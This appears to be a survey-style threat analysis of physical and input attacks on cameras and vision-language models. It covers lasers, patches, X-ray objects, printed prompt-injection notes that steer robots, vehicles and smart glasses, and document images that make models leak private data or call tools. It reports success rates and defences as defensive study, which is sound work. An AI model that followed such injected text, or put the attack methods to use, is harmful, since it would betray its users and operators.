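The attackers needed no knowledge of the software and no access to its pictures. Their main target was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a commercial drone that reacts to obstacles closer than six metres. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false obstacle was within that limit. Their attacks succeeded from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day. These figures are ranges rather than success rates, because the team tried each pattern only three times per setting.

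They also attacked the drone in flight. From seven metres, the lights stopped it while the pilot was pushing it forward. In another test, two powerful torches drove the drone off course while it was following a person. It flew at one metre per second, two to three metres above the ground, and a faster or higher drone would be harder to keep in the beam. The attack worked in rain, snow and wind.

The two studies use different names for the same amount of daylight, as sorting their outdoor results by brightness shows.

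| Light from the surroundings | Name in the study | Study | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 lux | Noon | Man and colleagues | 4 m | 0% of signs changed as intended |
| 4,000 lux | Dusk | Man and colleagues | 4 m | 51% |
| 4,000 lux | Day | Zhou and colleagues | Up to 7 m | False obstacle within 6 m of the drone |
| 30 lux | Night | Man and colleagues | 4 m | 42.9% |
| 0 lux | Night | Zhou and colleagues | Up to 13 m | False obstacle within 6 m of the drone |

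The seven-metre daytime range therefore applies to a dull day. Zhou and colleagues say that the attack can fail above 4,000 lux, because the camera shortens its exposure and the background stands out again. As the projectors were made brighter, the daytime range stopped growing at about half their default brightness, but the night-time range kept growing up to the highest brightness tested, though more slowly towards the end.

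Their work also partly tests GhostImage. In their trials, that attack was harder to carry out on cameras with anti-reflection coatings, which most commercial cameras now have. The coatings filter out most of the reflections and leave only the green ghosts, which can create a false obstacle but can't show an image of a stop sign.

An attacker with two lights can produce false obstacles at distances from 0.5 to 16 metres but can't set the distance precisely, which hardly matters if the aim is to stop a drone. The attack also worked on an Intel camera that combines stereo vision with infrared patterns, probably because the projectors washed out the patterns. Zhou and colleagues expect that the attack could fail on vehicles that also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

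### Blinding a camera, or striping its picture

Shining a strong light at a camera until the picture turns white takes less skill than either of these attacks. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which this worked only from 50 to 200 centimetres. Bursts of light from 50 centimetres blinded a widely used car camera for up to six seconds. A laser pointed straight at the lens caused about three seconds of complete blindness, while an infrared lamp had no effect.

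Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite the same earlier work as finding that ordinary LEDs must be within a few metres of the camera, in dark surroundings, to affect it. They consider a laser more realistic and assume it works from much further away. To simulate a laser's glare, they drew a large bright spot at a random place on stored driving images. This lowered a car detector's average precision from 84.62% to 61.53%. Average precision is a score that falls with both missed cars and false alarms. The test measured the damage from glare of that size, but not whether someone on a pavement could cause it.

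The owner can easily notice that a camera has gone white. Stripes are less obvious, and an attacker can produce them with a laser that flashes rapidly. Most modern cameras have a CMOS sensor with a rolling (line-by-line) shutter, so a short flash brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, give formulas for the width of a stripe, which come to roughly

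rows ≈ (t_exp + t_on) / Δt

where t_exp is the exposure time of each row, t_on is the length of the flash and Δt is the delay between one row and the next. On the surveillance camera they studied most closely, Δt was 18.5 microseconds and a cloudy day called for an exposure of 200 microseconds. A flash of 533 microseconds then brightens about 40 of the picture's 1,080 rows, and repeated flashes can spread such stripes over more than half of it.

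This attack works best in different lighting from the projector attacks. In dim surroundings, the camera exposes each row for longer. With a 10-millisecond exposure, even the shortest flash would brighten about 540 rows, so the fine stripes would merge into one broad band. In very bright surroundings, each row collects too little of the laser's light to produce strong stripes.

With laser equipment costing less than $90, Köhler and colleagues produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including a webcam, a phone and several security cameras. A camera that exposes all its rows at once showed none. They then recorded stripe patterns in a dark enclosure and laid them over about seven million frames of driving and surveillance video. At the exposure setting for a cloudy day, the patterns hid up to 90% of the objects that one detector had found and up to 65% of those found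 by a slower, more accurate one. Because the combination of stripes and street scenes was simulated, these rates don't show how far away the laser could be or how well someone could keep it aimed at a moving car.

Köhler and colleagues also tested how easily the owner would notice the attacks. A simple comparison of successive frames, set to never raise a false alarm, caught every blinded frame but only 6.55% of the striped ones. The 6.55% figure is for the very short exposures of a sunny day, when the stripes also hid fewer objects. A small addition to the detector's network recognised stripes with at least 98.8% accuracy, though they trained and tested it on the same kind of simulated frames.

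An attacker who cannot see the camera's output cannot control where the stripes fall, and so cannot choose which pedestrian to hide. If they could watch the video, they could adjust the laser's timing until the stripes covered the image rows containing that pedestrian. A guard with access to the monitors could pass this information to an accomplice with a laser, and together they could hide a chosen pedestrian, which neither could do alone.

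Someone who controls the lamps in a room can mislead a classifier without a laser. Köhler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Sayles and co-authors made a classifier misread a single object by modulating the light source in an enclosed space. A building manager has that kind of control indoors, but nobody has it on a street in daylight.

### Radio interference

A CCD is an older type of sensor that has almost disappeared from consumer devices but survives in barcode scanners, microscopes and telescopes. It exposes all its pixels at once, then passes their electric charges along row by row to a single amplifier, which measures them one at a time. Radio waves can induce extra voltage along this path. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, write the brightness of a pixel as

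Y = α(C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge from light, C_m is the charge from the attacker and α is the amplification. The sensor has no means of telling the two charges apart. C_m can't be negative, so the attacker can brighten pixels but not darken them, and a pixel that is already white stays as it is.

Since the amplifier handles one pixel at a time, a signal that changes at the same rate can draw a picture. In a dark, shielded box, with the antenna three centimetres from the camera, the researchers injected an image of a conference banner, and Google's image-reading service read the text correctly. As with the laser, an attacker who can't see the output can't line the signal up with the start of a frame, so the picture lands at a random position, often split across two frames, with the wrong colours.

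Disrupting an image is easier than drawing something in it. A program that reads barcodes from the camera succeeded in over 99% of frames with good exposure, but in only 1% under random interference at the camera settings most favourable to the attacker. Longer exposures made the attack less effective. The 100-milliwatt transmitter was again three centimetres away. It had no useful effect beyond 50 centimetres, and the box was too small to test greater distances. The standard formula for radio transmission suggests that ten times the distance would require a hundred times the power, or a more directional antenna.

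The same experiment had no effect on two CMOS cameras (a Logitech webcam and an Axis surveillance camera), although the laser had produced stripes on both models. The table should therefore list the actor as someone who can leave a transmitter next to a CCD scanner, such as a warehouse worker or a cleaner. They don't need a view of the lens, and someone nearby would see nothing unusual about the light.

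### Touching the lens

A person who can reach the camera can cover the lens, which stops it working but is obvious to anyone who checks the picture. A nearly transparent sticker is harder to notice. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Camera Stickers*, computed an arrangement of small translucent dots, printed it and placed it over a camera's lens. The dots were so close to the lens that they were far out of focus and appeared as faint, blurred patches in every picture. The sticker made a classifier mistake one kind of object for another, chosen kind in 49.6% of cases. The attack was white-box, and the dots were designed for that classifier.

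The attacker needs to touch the camera only once to affect every frame until someone cleans the lens. They can't alter pictures individually, because the same blurred patches appear in every picture. The attack has a narrow reach but allows an almost unlimited number of attempts. Window cleaners and installers can touch the camera during their normal work, and so can passers-by if it is at head height.

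All these optical experiments tested classifiers and detectors from 2021 or earlier, so their success rates can't be used to predict results with newer models. A better model may resist a pattern that fooled an older one, but the lens limits how much light and detail reach any model, and none can restore a picture that is entirely white.

### Replacing the feed

Someone who controls the data after it leaves the sensor is not bound by physical limits such as daylight, distance and lens quality. They can replace the feed on the cable from the camera, in the recorder or computer that receives the pictures, or on the network between them. This person might be a maintenance contractor with legitimate access to the equipment, an employee with the administrator's password, or an intruder who has broken into the network. If the receiving software accepts anything in the right format, each of them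 can send it any frame, so R(x) is the set of all possible images, whatever the real scene x.

The simplest attack on a camera feed is to replay an old recording. Yesterday's footage of an empty corridor contains no adversarial pattern, and a model can correctly report that it shows nobody while someone is in the corridor today. Making the model more accurate or robust doesn't help, because it is being given the wrong footage. The owner needs evidence that each frame is new and came from the right camera, such as a timestamp and cryptographic signature that the camera adds.

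Modas and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of their survey of vehicles because the attacker "already has complete access to the system". That exclusion is sensible when the attacker is a stranger at the roadside. But access to the feed is not always hard to get, and it doesn't imply control of the model. When a bank checks a customer's face through the customer's own phone, the customer controls the camera but not the bank's model. The customer can run software that acts as a camera and supplies a prepared video, without breaking into any of the bank's systems.

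Standards for identity checks treat attacks in front of the camera separately from attacks on its feed. ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows a genuine camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet or a mask. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, covers feed replacement, which it calls an injection attack. It separates how the data gets in from what the data contains, so the same forged video can fall under either standard, depending on whether the impostor plays it on a tablet in front of the lens or sends it straight to the software.

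Tests for presentation attacks provide little information about injection attacks, and vice versa. A check for presentation attacks can look for the flatness of a photograph, the glare on a tablet's screen or the edge of a mask. An injected video of a real person has none of these signs because no photograph, tablet or mask was in front of the lens. Asking the person to turn their head defeats a fixed recording but may not stop software that generates a false face live. Investigators have documented real frauds by injection.

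Hospital scans are vulnerable to the same kind of tampering between the scanner and the radiologist. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them. A neural network replaces only a small region of the scan with realistic tissue. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and declared the patient healthy in 94% of those with tumours removed. After the researchers warned them, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The altered scans also fooled an AI system for lung-cancer screening.

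To find out whether an outsider could get the necessary access, the team tested a working hospital with its permission. One member waited until cleaners opened the doors at night, then took about 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner and the hospital's network. The device could read and alter scans in transit because they were unencrypted. This test covered only one hospital, and the diagnoses come from a separate experiment with only three readers.

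The device in the cable could have sent any image, but a picture of a cat would have alerted the staff. To mislead a radiologist, the attacker has to start from the patient's own scan and produce one that looks genuine, so only non-suspicious inputs are useful. If a screening program runs before any person opens the scan, that limit does not apply at the first stage. Encrypting the connection would have blocked the device, but not an administrator with access to the archive. A signature added by the scanner would expose changes at either point if the software that opens the scan checks the signature.

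## Experiments on objects and printed text in the camera's view

A camera above a sorting table records the goods on it, anything left beside them and the room behind. Different people control each of these. The owner or supplier of an inspected object can choose its shape, material and surface, and often its packaging. A passer-by can add something small, such as a sticker or a note, and choose where and when to leave it. Whoever controls the surroundings, such as a shop manager or a landlord, can put up large signs, keep them up for months and arrange the furniture so that people approach the signs head-on.

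People who place objects or printed text in a camera's view can't fully control how they appear in the image. A supplier doesn't decide which way up a part will lie on the conveyor, or what will lie next to it. A passer-by's note may end up behind a box or at a sharp angle to the camera. Few of these people know what task the model has. That hardly matters at a passport gate, where the software always does the same job, but it matters a lot with an assistant whose owner can ask it anything.

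### Why patches suit physical access

Attackers rarely control every pixel of a picture, as NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* points out, but they may be able to alter part of an object and have less need to hide the change. Researchers therefore study patches, which one can write as

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Like the seller with one product photograph on a web page, the attacker can set any colour inside the patch and change nothing outside it, which suits a person with a sticker much better than the small-perturbation rule does. The pattern can be conspicuous because people are used to labels and posters, and in some places nobody is looking. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks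 in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which deals with shops that have no staff, describes patches as deliberately noticeable.

With a printed patch, though, the attacker controls neither p nor M exactly. The printer, lighting and camera alter the colours, and the patch's size and position in the picture depend on where the camera is. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured the effect on two object detectors, programs that find and label the objects in a picture. Without a patch, one detector's average confidence in the objects was 0.96. A patch inserted with software lowered this to 0.55, but the same kind of patch lowered it only to 0.88 when printed. The other detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with the digital patch and only to 0.93 with the printed one. Detectors are also harder to attack than the classifiers in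 many early experiments, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025).

Researchers can make a printed patch more reliable by testing the pattern at many positions, angles and brightness levels while they design it. NVIDIA recommends this because patches made by its own simpler method need pixel-perfect placement and would probably fail if printed as stickers.

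The company's demonstration also shows how varied harmful outputs can be. Its engineers altered a picture of a red traffic light so that an open vision-language model, asked whether to stop or go, answered "go". The same method made it answer "eject", which wasn't one of the choices. The engineers had full access to the model and knew the question in advance.

### A patch that makes robots fail

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a patch to attack world action models, which are robot controllers that learn to predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. Several of these controllers reuse a published visual encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The researchers designed the patch on this encoder, using six pictures from a single task and without querying the controllers. They searched for the pattern that changed the encoder's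 output the most.

The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. In simulation, it cut one controller's success rate from 97.65% to zero on a set of 40 tasks, and a second patch cut it from 90.86% to zero on another set of 50. With randomly coloured patches in the same place, the success rates were 81.45% and 79.20%, so hiding part of the view explains little of the drop. Three other controllers, attacked with the same two patches, succeeded 1.45%, 1.00% and 10.60% of the time.

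A small patch can do this because the encoder uses attention, a mechanism that combines information from different parts of the picture. After the attention step, about 71% of the change (measured by its squared size) lay outside the patch, compared with under 1% for a random patch. The shared encoder probably also explains the transfer. Patches made with other researchers' methods for a different family of robot controllers did little more damage here than random ones.

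Even brief access could cause lasting trouble. When Lu and colleagues removed the patch partway through a task, the commands to the gripper began to recover the next time the controller planned its movements. But an object the robot had already dropped could stay out of place.

These results assume an attacker who can replace pixels in the model's input and keep the patch at the same position in every frame, which a printed patch doesn't guarantee. When the researchers moved the patch to the other corners of the picture without redesigning it, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of attempts. They could design an equally effective patch for each corner, but someone who sticks a patch to a table can't be sure where it will appear in the picture, or that the robot's arm won't pass in front of it. Size also mattered, with the robot succeeding in 65.60% of attempts when the patch covered 3.35%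 of the input but only 3.85% when it covered 3.96%.

The paper also reports a test on a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. One controller's success rate fell from 92% to zero and another's from 80% to 20%, with 50 trials in each condition. But the paper doesn't say whether the team printed the patch or inserted it into the camera's picture, and its ethics statement says all the experiments took place in simulation. For now, the attack belongs in the table under the camera feed, with the object in view listed as an untested possibility.

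### Objects that interfere with X-ray inspection

A traveller with a suitcase has the owner's kind of reach, but printed patterns are useless against an X-ray scanner. The strength of a beam that has passed through an object is

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

where I₀ is its original strength, x is the thickness of the object and μ depends on the material. Surface colour doesn't appear in the formula. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, therefore computed shapes instead, and printed them in metal to go in the luggage near a prohibited item such as a knife. They didn't allow the metal to cover the item, partly because a traveller can't control the angle of the scan and so can't rely on one object hiding another.

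The first tests of the idea used stored X-ray pictures, with full access to the detector. The detector's average precision across all kinds of item was 74.02 out of 100 on ordinary pictures. Adding metal pieces without working out their shape or position lowered it to 67.79, and adding pieces with computed shapes in the best positions lowered it to 23.05. The attack seemed to fail for some large items, such as laptops.

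The team printed 16 iron objects, packed them with everyday belongings and scanned them on a commercial machine of a type common in stations and airports. The best positions lowered one detector's score from 91.35 to 33.16. Shifting the objects slightly and rotating them by up to 30 degrees raised it to 50.97, and placing them at random in the case raised it to 76.17. The score of a detector with a different design also fell, from 95.35 to 24.67 with the best positions, 57.38 with the shifts and rotations, and 75.57 with random placement.

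A real traveller is likely to do worse than the lowest of these scores suggests. The software that searched for the best position used an X-ray picture of the bag and the location of the prohibited item in it. A traveller would have to guess both, and the contents of a bag shift on the way to the airport. Inspectors also won't let anyone send a bag through repeatedly to see what works.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so a folding knife reported as a utility knife lowered the detector's score. An inspector would presumably open the bag for either knife. A smuggler needs the item to disappear from the detector's output. The researchers describe this as a more difficult attack and studied it separately. They also couldn't use the scanner's own detection software, because it is a trade secret, so they ran research detectors on the scanner's pictures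 instead.

The owner of a bag can also use simpler methods. *STING-BEE* (2025), which presents a vision-language model for baggage scans, includes a scan of a power bank under a metal grid and some coat hangers, with loose cables as a distraction. Arranging a bag this way takes no computation and doesn't require an oddly shaped piece of iron that the traveller might have to explain.

Published attacks on customs, parcel or factory inspection seem to be scarce. X-ray researchers still cite the 2023 experiment, as *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) does. A threat map for a factory therefore has to extrapolate from the suitcase experiment. A supplier of machine parts can choose the shape of each part, as the traveller can with an object in a suitcase, and can also choose its surface, which matters if the factory inspects with ordinary cameras. The supplier may send thousands of parts a year and learn which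 ones the factory rejects, which allows far more attempts than a traveller gets. But a part has to fit the machine, and this limits its shape much more than having to fit in a suitcase would.

### Printed notes on a sorting table

Since vision-language models can read, an attacker can put a written instruction in view instead of a computed pattern. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this on a table with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. They used still photographs, without moving a robot. Each model received an overhead photograph and a command, and answered with the item to pick up, the basket to put it in and a brief explanation. They combined 20 printed notes with three layouts of the table and three wordings of the command, and ran each combination ten times per model. They counted an attack as successful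 when the model's choice matched what the note called for.

The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly greeting printed on the same kind of paper had no effect, so the successes depended on the notes' content.

Notes written to look like orders from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked best. Depending on how the robot's command was worded, they succeeded in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini and in 6.0% to 13.3% with Qwen. Generic warehouse-style labels never worked. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only if the command stated a rule, and then succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o, 38% with Gemini and 6% with Qwen. An attacker who doesn't know the command can't count on these notes, but false orders worked with all three wordings of the command. The layout of the table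 made little difference.

The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 trials where the attack succeeded, so the models had evidently read the note and put it ahead of the command. When Qwen resisted, about 80% of its explanations didn't mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues infer that Qwen overlooks text in the scene rather than being better at judging it, and that a more prominent note might succeed. This is plausible, but Qwen could also have read the note and left it out of a brief explanation.

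They then tried three defences. One added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. Another asked the same model, in a separate call, to check the plan against the original command. The third used software to cover all text before the model received the picture.

| Model | No defence | Instruction to ignore text | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
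| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences prevented between 75% and 100% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. The researchers tested them only on the same 20 notes and did not try new notes written to get round the defences. Covering all text also prevents a robot from doing jobs that require reading, such as finding a shelf by its label or telling two medicines apart.

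### A vehicle that reads a paper bag

A passer-by usually can't see a robot's instructions or test attacks on it. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker with the same limits, who knows only public facts such as the system's name. They put text on ordinary objects such as a paper bag, a book or a poster. They chose the wording and location without querying the target, using other, openly available models to estimate which texts would stay readable and which parts of a scene would attract the most attention.

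The experiments tested the attack on a small ground vehicle. A vision-language model chose the vehicle's movements from camera images. The first column of numbers gives the overall success rate in navigation, and the other columns come from separate tests of distance and angle.

| Model | Overall | At 1 m | At 5 m | Head-on | At 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 93% | 36% | 93% | 12% |
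| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 98% | 21% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98% | 96% | 31% | 99% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 17% | 95% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 99% | 28% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 80% | 81% | 5% | 67% | 3% |

At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, no model followed the text in more than 31% of trials, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Camera shake on rough grass also reduced success, to between 25% and 55%. Darkness mattered less, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night. Distance is less of an obstacle than the table suggests if the text lies on the vehicle's route, because the vehicle will drive up to it. Moving the same text between three places in one scene had a modest effect, with success rates from 70% to 87%.

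Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the model's reply, so a reply that mentioned the word while rejecting the instruction would count. The attack text also addressed the system by name. In a small preliminary test, all four models followed text with the right name and ignored text with a wrong one. A stranger can easily learn the name of a popular product, but perhaps not the name a company has given its own robot.

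### Smart glasses

A person wearing smart glasses acts on the model's answer. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed printed text in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs of them through Meta's glasses. It then asked 12 models questions about the photographs, including whether the way ahead was safe. Three of the six tests involved a decision or a refusal to help. The success rates below are for those three tests, with the text within two metres and in good light.

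| Model | Refuses to help | Gives wrong direction | Misses a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 31% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
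| Qwen3-VL 30B | 42% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 31% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% | 4% | 19% |

The rates differ in steps of almost four percentage points, which suggests about 26 trials per rate, so small differences mean little. The paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest real-world rate, well below several of these figures. Attempts to make the models describe people or events negatively, or use offensive words, generally succeeded less often, although Gemini 3 Flash gave biased descriptions of people in 92% of cases.

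A model's overall rank predicts little about its performance on a particular task. Gemini 3 Flash never missed the hazard but often gave the wrong direction, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Distance again had a large effect. Averaged over the tests, the rate for the largest Qwen model fell from 66.7% at 1 metre to 28.6% at 2.5 metres, and GPT-4o's fell from 26.2% to zero.

All three studies tested GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on the sorting table, 95% on the vehicle and between zero and 62% in the three tests above. The studies used different tasks and texts and defined success differently. Li and colleagues counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model didn't attribute it to the sign, since a wearer who hears about a sign may become suspicious. None of the three studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026, so their rates, like those of the optical attacks,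 can't predict results with newer products.

Samarakoon and colleagues cite CHAI, a 2025 study by Burbano and co-authors that used computer-designed text in the surroundings to mislead vision-language models in drone, driving and navigation tasks. Text has to be large enough for a drone's camera to read from the air, so someone who controls a roof or a car park has an advantage over a passer-by with a sheet of paper.

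### More people can write a note than design a patch

Designing a patch takes software, a suitable model to practise on and some training in machine learning, whereas anyone who can write can leave a note. Some skill in wording still helps, and Li and colleagues got better results with texts they had screened beforehand, but a person can practise wording on a public chatbot. The entry for written notes in the table's "knowledge" column is therefore close to "none", and cleaners, customers and delivery drivers join the list of actors who can carry out the attack.

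Notes are also easy for people to see, unlike the lens flare and stripes of the optical attacks. Li and colleagues partly got round this by using text in a language the wearer can't read, and fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Text in this ink stays invisible until somebody switches on the lamp, so an attacker can choose when it appears. This requires access to both the object and the lighting, which one person may have or two may share.

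A note can stay up for weeks and reach every robot or pair of smart glasses within range, so the number of attempts depends on how busy the place is. The attacker can't choose who passes or what they ask. For example, a sign that gives a false direction has no effect on a user who has asked for a menu translation.

Some text in the scene comes from people entitled to put it there, such as a warehouse manager who tapes up a notice that the blue basket is out of use. A forged notice with the same words produces the same picture, so the model can't tell from the image which one to obey. A filter for suspicious text has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues built one that blurs only the text it scores as risky, which keeps most signs readable. It cut missed hazards from 100% to 15% with the largest Qwen model and from 62% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4, but a forged notice that looks routine may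 still get through. The owner can avoid the problem by sending real changes to the robot through a separate channel, such as a password-protected control panel, and having the robot treat text in the scene only as information about the scene.

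## Experiments on documents and web pages

A person who emails an image file can choose every pixel, although the recipient's software may resize or compress the image. By contrast, a person who leaves a note on a table can't be sure that a camera will capture it at a readable size and angle. Web pages also reach an agent without a camera, but most of the people who contribute to a page control only a small part of it.

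### Documents have to pass as genuine

A sender who chooses every pixel of a document is still outside the unconstrained class, because the recipient will accept only a document that suits its purpose. A supplier who wants payment must name an order that the customer placed and ask for roughly the agreed price. A job applicant's form needs the employer's boxes and headings. A scanned licence must look like a licence, and the photograph in an insurance claim has to show the insured car with believable damage.

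Write D for the set of documents that the recipient will accept. The sender needs an image that is in D and also in H, the set of harmful inputs:

R_A(x) ∩ D ∩ H ≠ ∅

The recipient's procedures determine D. If a clerk opens every invoice before payment, the file must look normal to a person. If software pays small invoices automatically, the file only has to pass the software's checks. A clerk who reviews it a month later may notice something odd, but the money will already be gone. A document can also be harmful without misleading the model, such as when the model correctly reads an invoice for goods the supplier never delivered.

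Senders also differ in what they risk. A supplier is easy to trace because its invoice carries its name and bank details, whereas a stranger who applies for a job under a false name risks little.

People who submit medical images can have a strong financial motive to alter them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, outlined why various people in health care might attack diagnostic software, with billions of dollars depending on its outputs. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), the same group expected algorithms to start making payment decisions. They stressed that end users can manipulate a model's output without touching its training or gaining access to the model. They compared this with upcoding, an existing practice in which providers look for combinations of billing codes that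 raise their payment.

A clinic that takes a scan and uses it to bill an insurer is an end user of this kind. Because it supplies the image itself, the clinic doesn't need a device on a hospital's network cable, like the one in the CT-GAN experiment, and it can choose which patient and scan to start from.

*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on AI in ophthalmology, summarises Finlayson and colleagues' argument that two features of medical imaging make it easier for a clinic to carry out an attack. Clinics take images in standard ways, so an altered image doesn't have to survive changes in light or position. And when the correct diagnosis is open to dispute, experts may find it hard to tell how much an alteration influenced the result.

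These arguments concern motive and access, and their examples are hypothetical. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose staff included two of the article's authors, said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

### One image against commercial models

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who supplies only a document image. The user asks a vision-language model a specific question about the document. The attacker can't change this question, the model's other instructions or its tools, and can't see the model's internals, but can send images to the same model beforehand and read its answers.

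Many earlier tests left out the user's question or let the attacker choose it, so the image didn't have to compete with a real task. Other tests counted a single word or a slanted description as a success. Chen and colleagues set two harder goals and tried each on 100 documents. One was to make the model reveal a particular fact from an invented user profile, which its instructions told it to keep private. The other was to make it call a software tool with the exact name and details the attacker had picked, although its instructions allowed the call only if the user's request required it. A model that merely described the call, or wrote code for it, did not count.

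The attacker adds a line of text to the image, asking the model for a particular piece of output. The model can supply it and still answer the user.

| Model | Private fact revealed | Tool call made | Tool call with an earlier kind of written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% | 24% |
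| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% | 1% |

The first three models are commercial. The others are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The new attack elicited tool calls from commercial models at least 47% of the time, and it achieved each goal on open-weight models at least 82% of the time. The earlier written instructions, which describe what the attacker wants done, never got a private fact out of a commercial model.

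Attacks that compute pixel changes did even worse. Chen and colleagues tried three, preparing the images on openly available models in the hope that they would transfer. Two of the attacks scored 0% on every model for both goals, including the method of Wu and co-authors, which had succeeded 67% of the time in its original tests on web agents. The third reached at most 1% for private facts and 10% for tool calls.

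One possible reason is the number of answers a language model can give. A classifier with K classes has only K possible answers, so an imprecise change to the image may be enough to produce the wrong one. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens (words and fragments of words) has N^L possible answers of length L, which is 10^100 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 20 tokens. A tool call can fail if a single token is wrong. Pixel changes that steer one model to an exact answer are therefore unlikely to steer another model to the same one. Written words are more likely to work across models, because all these models can read text.

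The attacker needs practice. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 attempts per document, in 50 rounds of 32. Successful attacks on tool calls took a median of one round against Gemini, 12 against GPT-5.5 and 17 against Claude. When the researchers reused texts that had worked before, without further search, the success rate was 75% against Gemini and 6% against each of the other two. Someone with an account on the service can practise in private and then send the customer a single invoice, so a limit on invoices wouldn't help much.

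A clerk could spot the added line in most of these attacks. When the researchers lowered its contrast until it almost matched the page, the tool-call rate fell to 0% with Claude and GPT-5.5, but only to 77% with Gemini. Very small print had a similar effect, with success rates of 7% for Claude, 5% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Gemini. A supplier whose customer uses Gemini could therefore choose text that a clerk would probably overlook. With Claude and GPT-5.5, the line has to be legible, so the attack mostly suits files that nobody opens. Moving the text elsewhere on the page reduced success to 18% or less with these two models, which suggests that someone who can fill in only one box of a form would do worse than someone who designs the whole document.

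None of seven simple defences brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three commercial models. An instruction to call tools only at the user's request lowered it to 8% with Claude and 18% with Gemini, but only to 46% with GPT-5.5. Blurring the text by halving the image's resolution and then restoring its size lowered the rate to 4% with GPT-5.5, 25% with Claude and 57% with Gemini. The most consistent defence had another model extract the document's text and pass it on with a warning that it was untrusted, which lowered the rate to 21% with GPT-5.5, 6% with Claude and 5% with Gemini. The attackers prepared their images without any defence in place, so attackers who practise against a defence may succeed more often.

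The set-up may also have helped the attacker, because the commercial models received the image as part of the user's message. Many agents instead fetch documents through a tool. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective there, because developers train models to give less weight to tool results than to user messages.

### When the sender has to guess

A supplier rarely knows exactly what the customer will ask the model. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues took text that had worked with one document and question, put it on a different document and asked a different question. They also tested an attacker who doesn't know which model the customer uses and practises on Claude Opus 4.7 instead.

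| Model | Request and model known | Request unknown | Model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 56% | 39% |

The figures are for tool calls. Guessing lowers them, but even at the lowest rate, one document in five works. The researchers didn't test an attacker who has to guess both the request and the model, as most strangers would. But some requests are easy to guess. An accounts department, for example, probably asks for the same few details from every invoice.

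### A chat agent with access to its owner's computer

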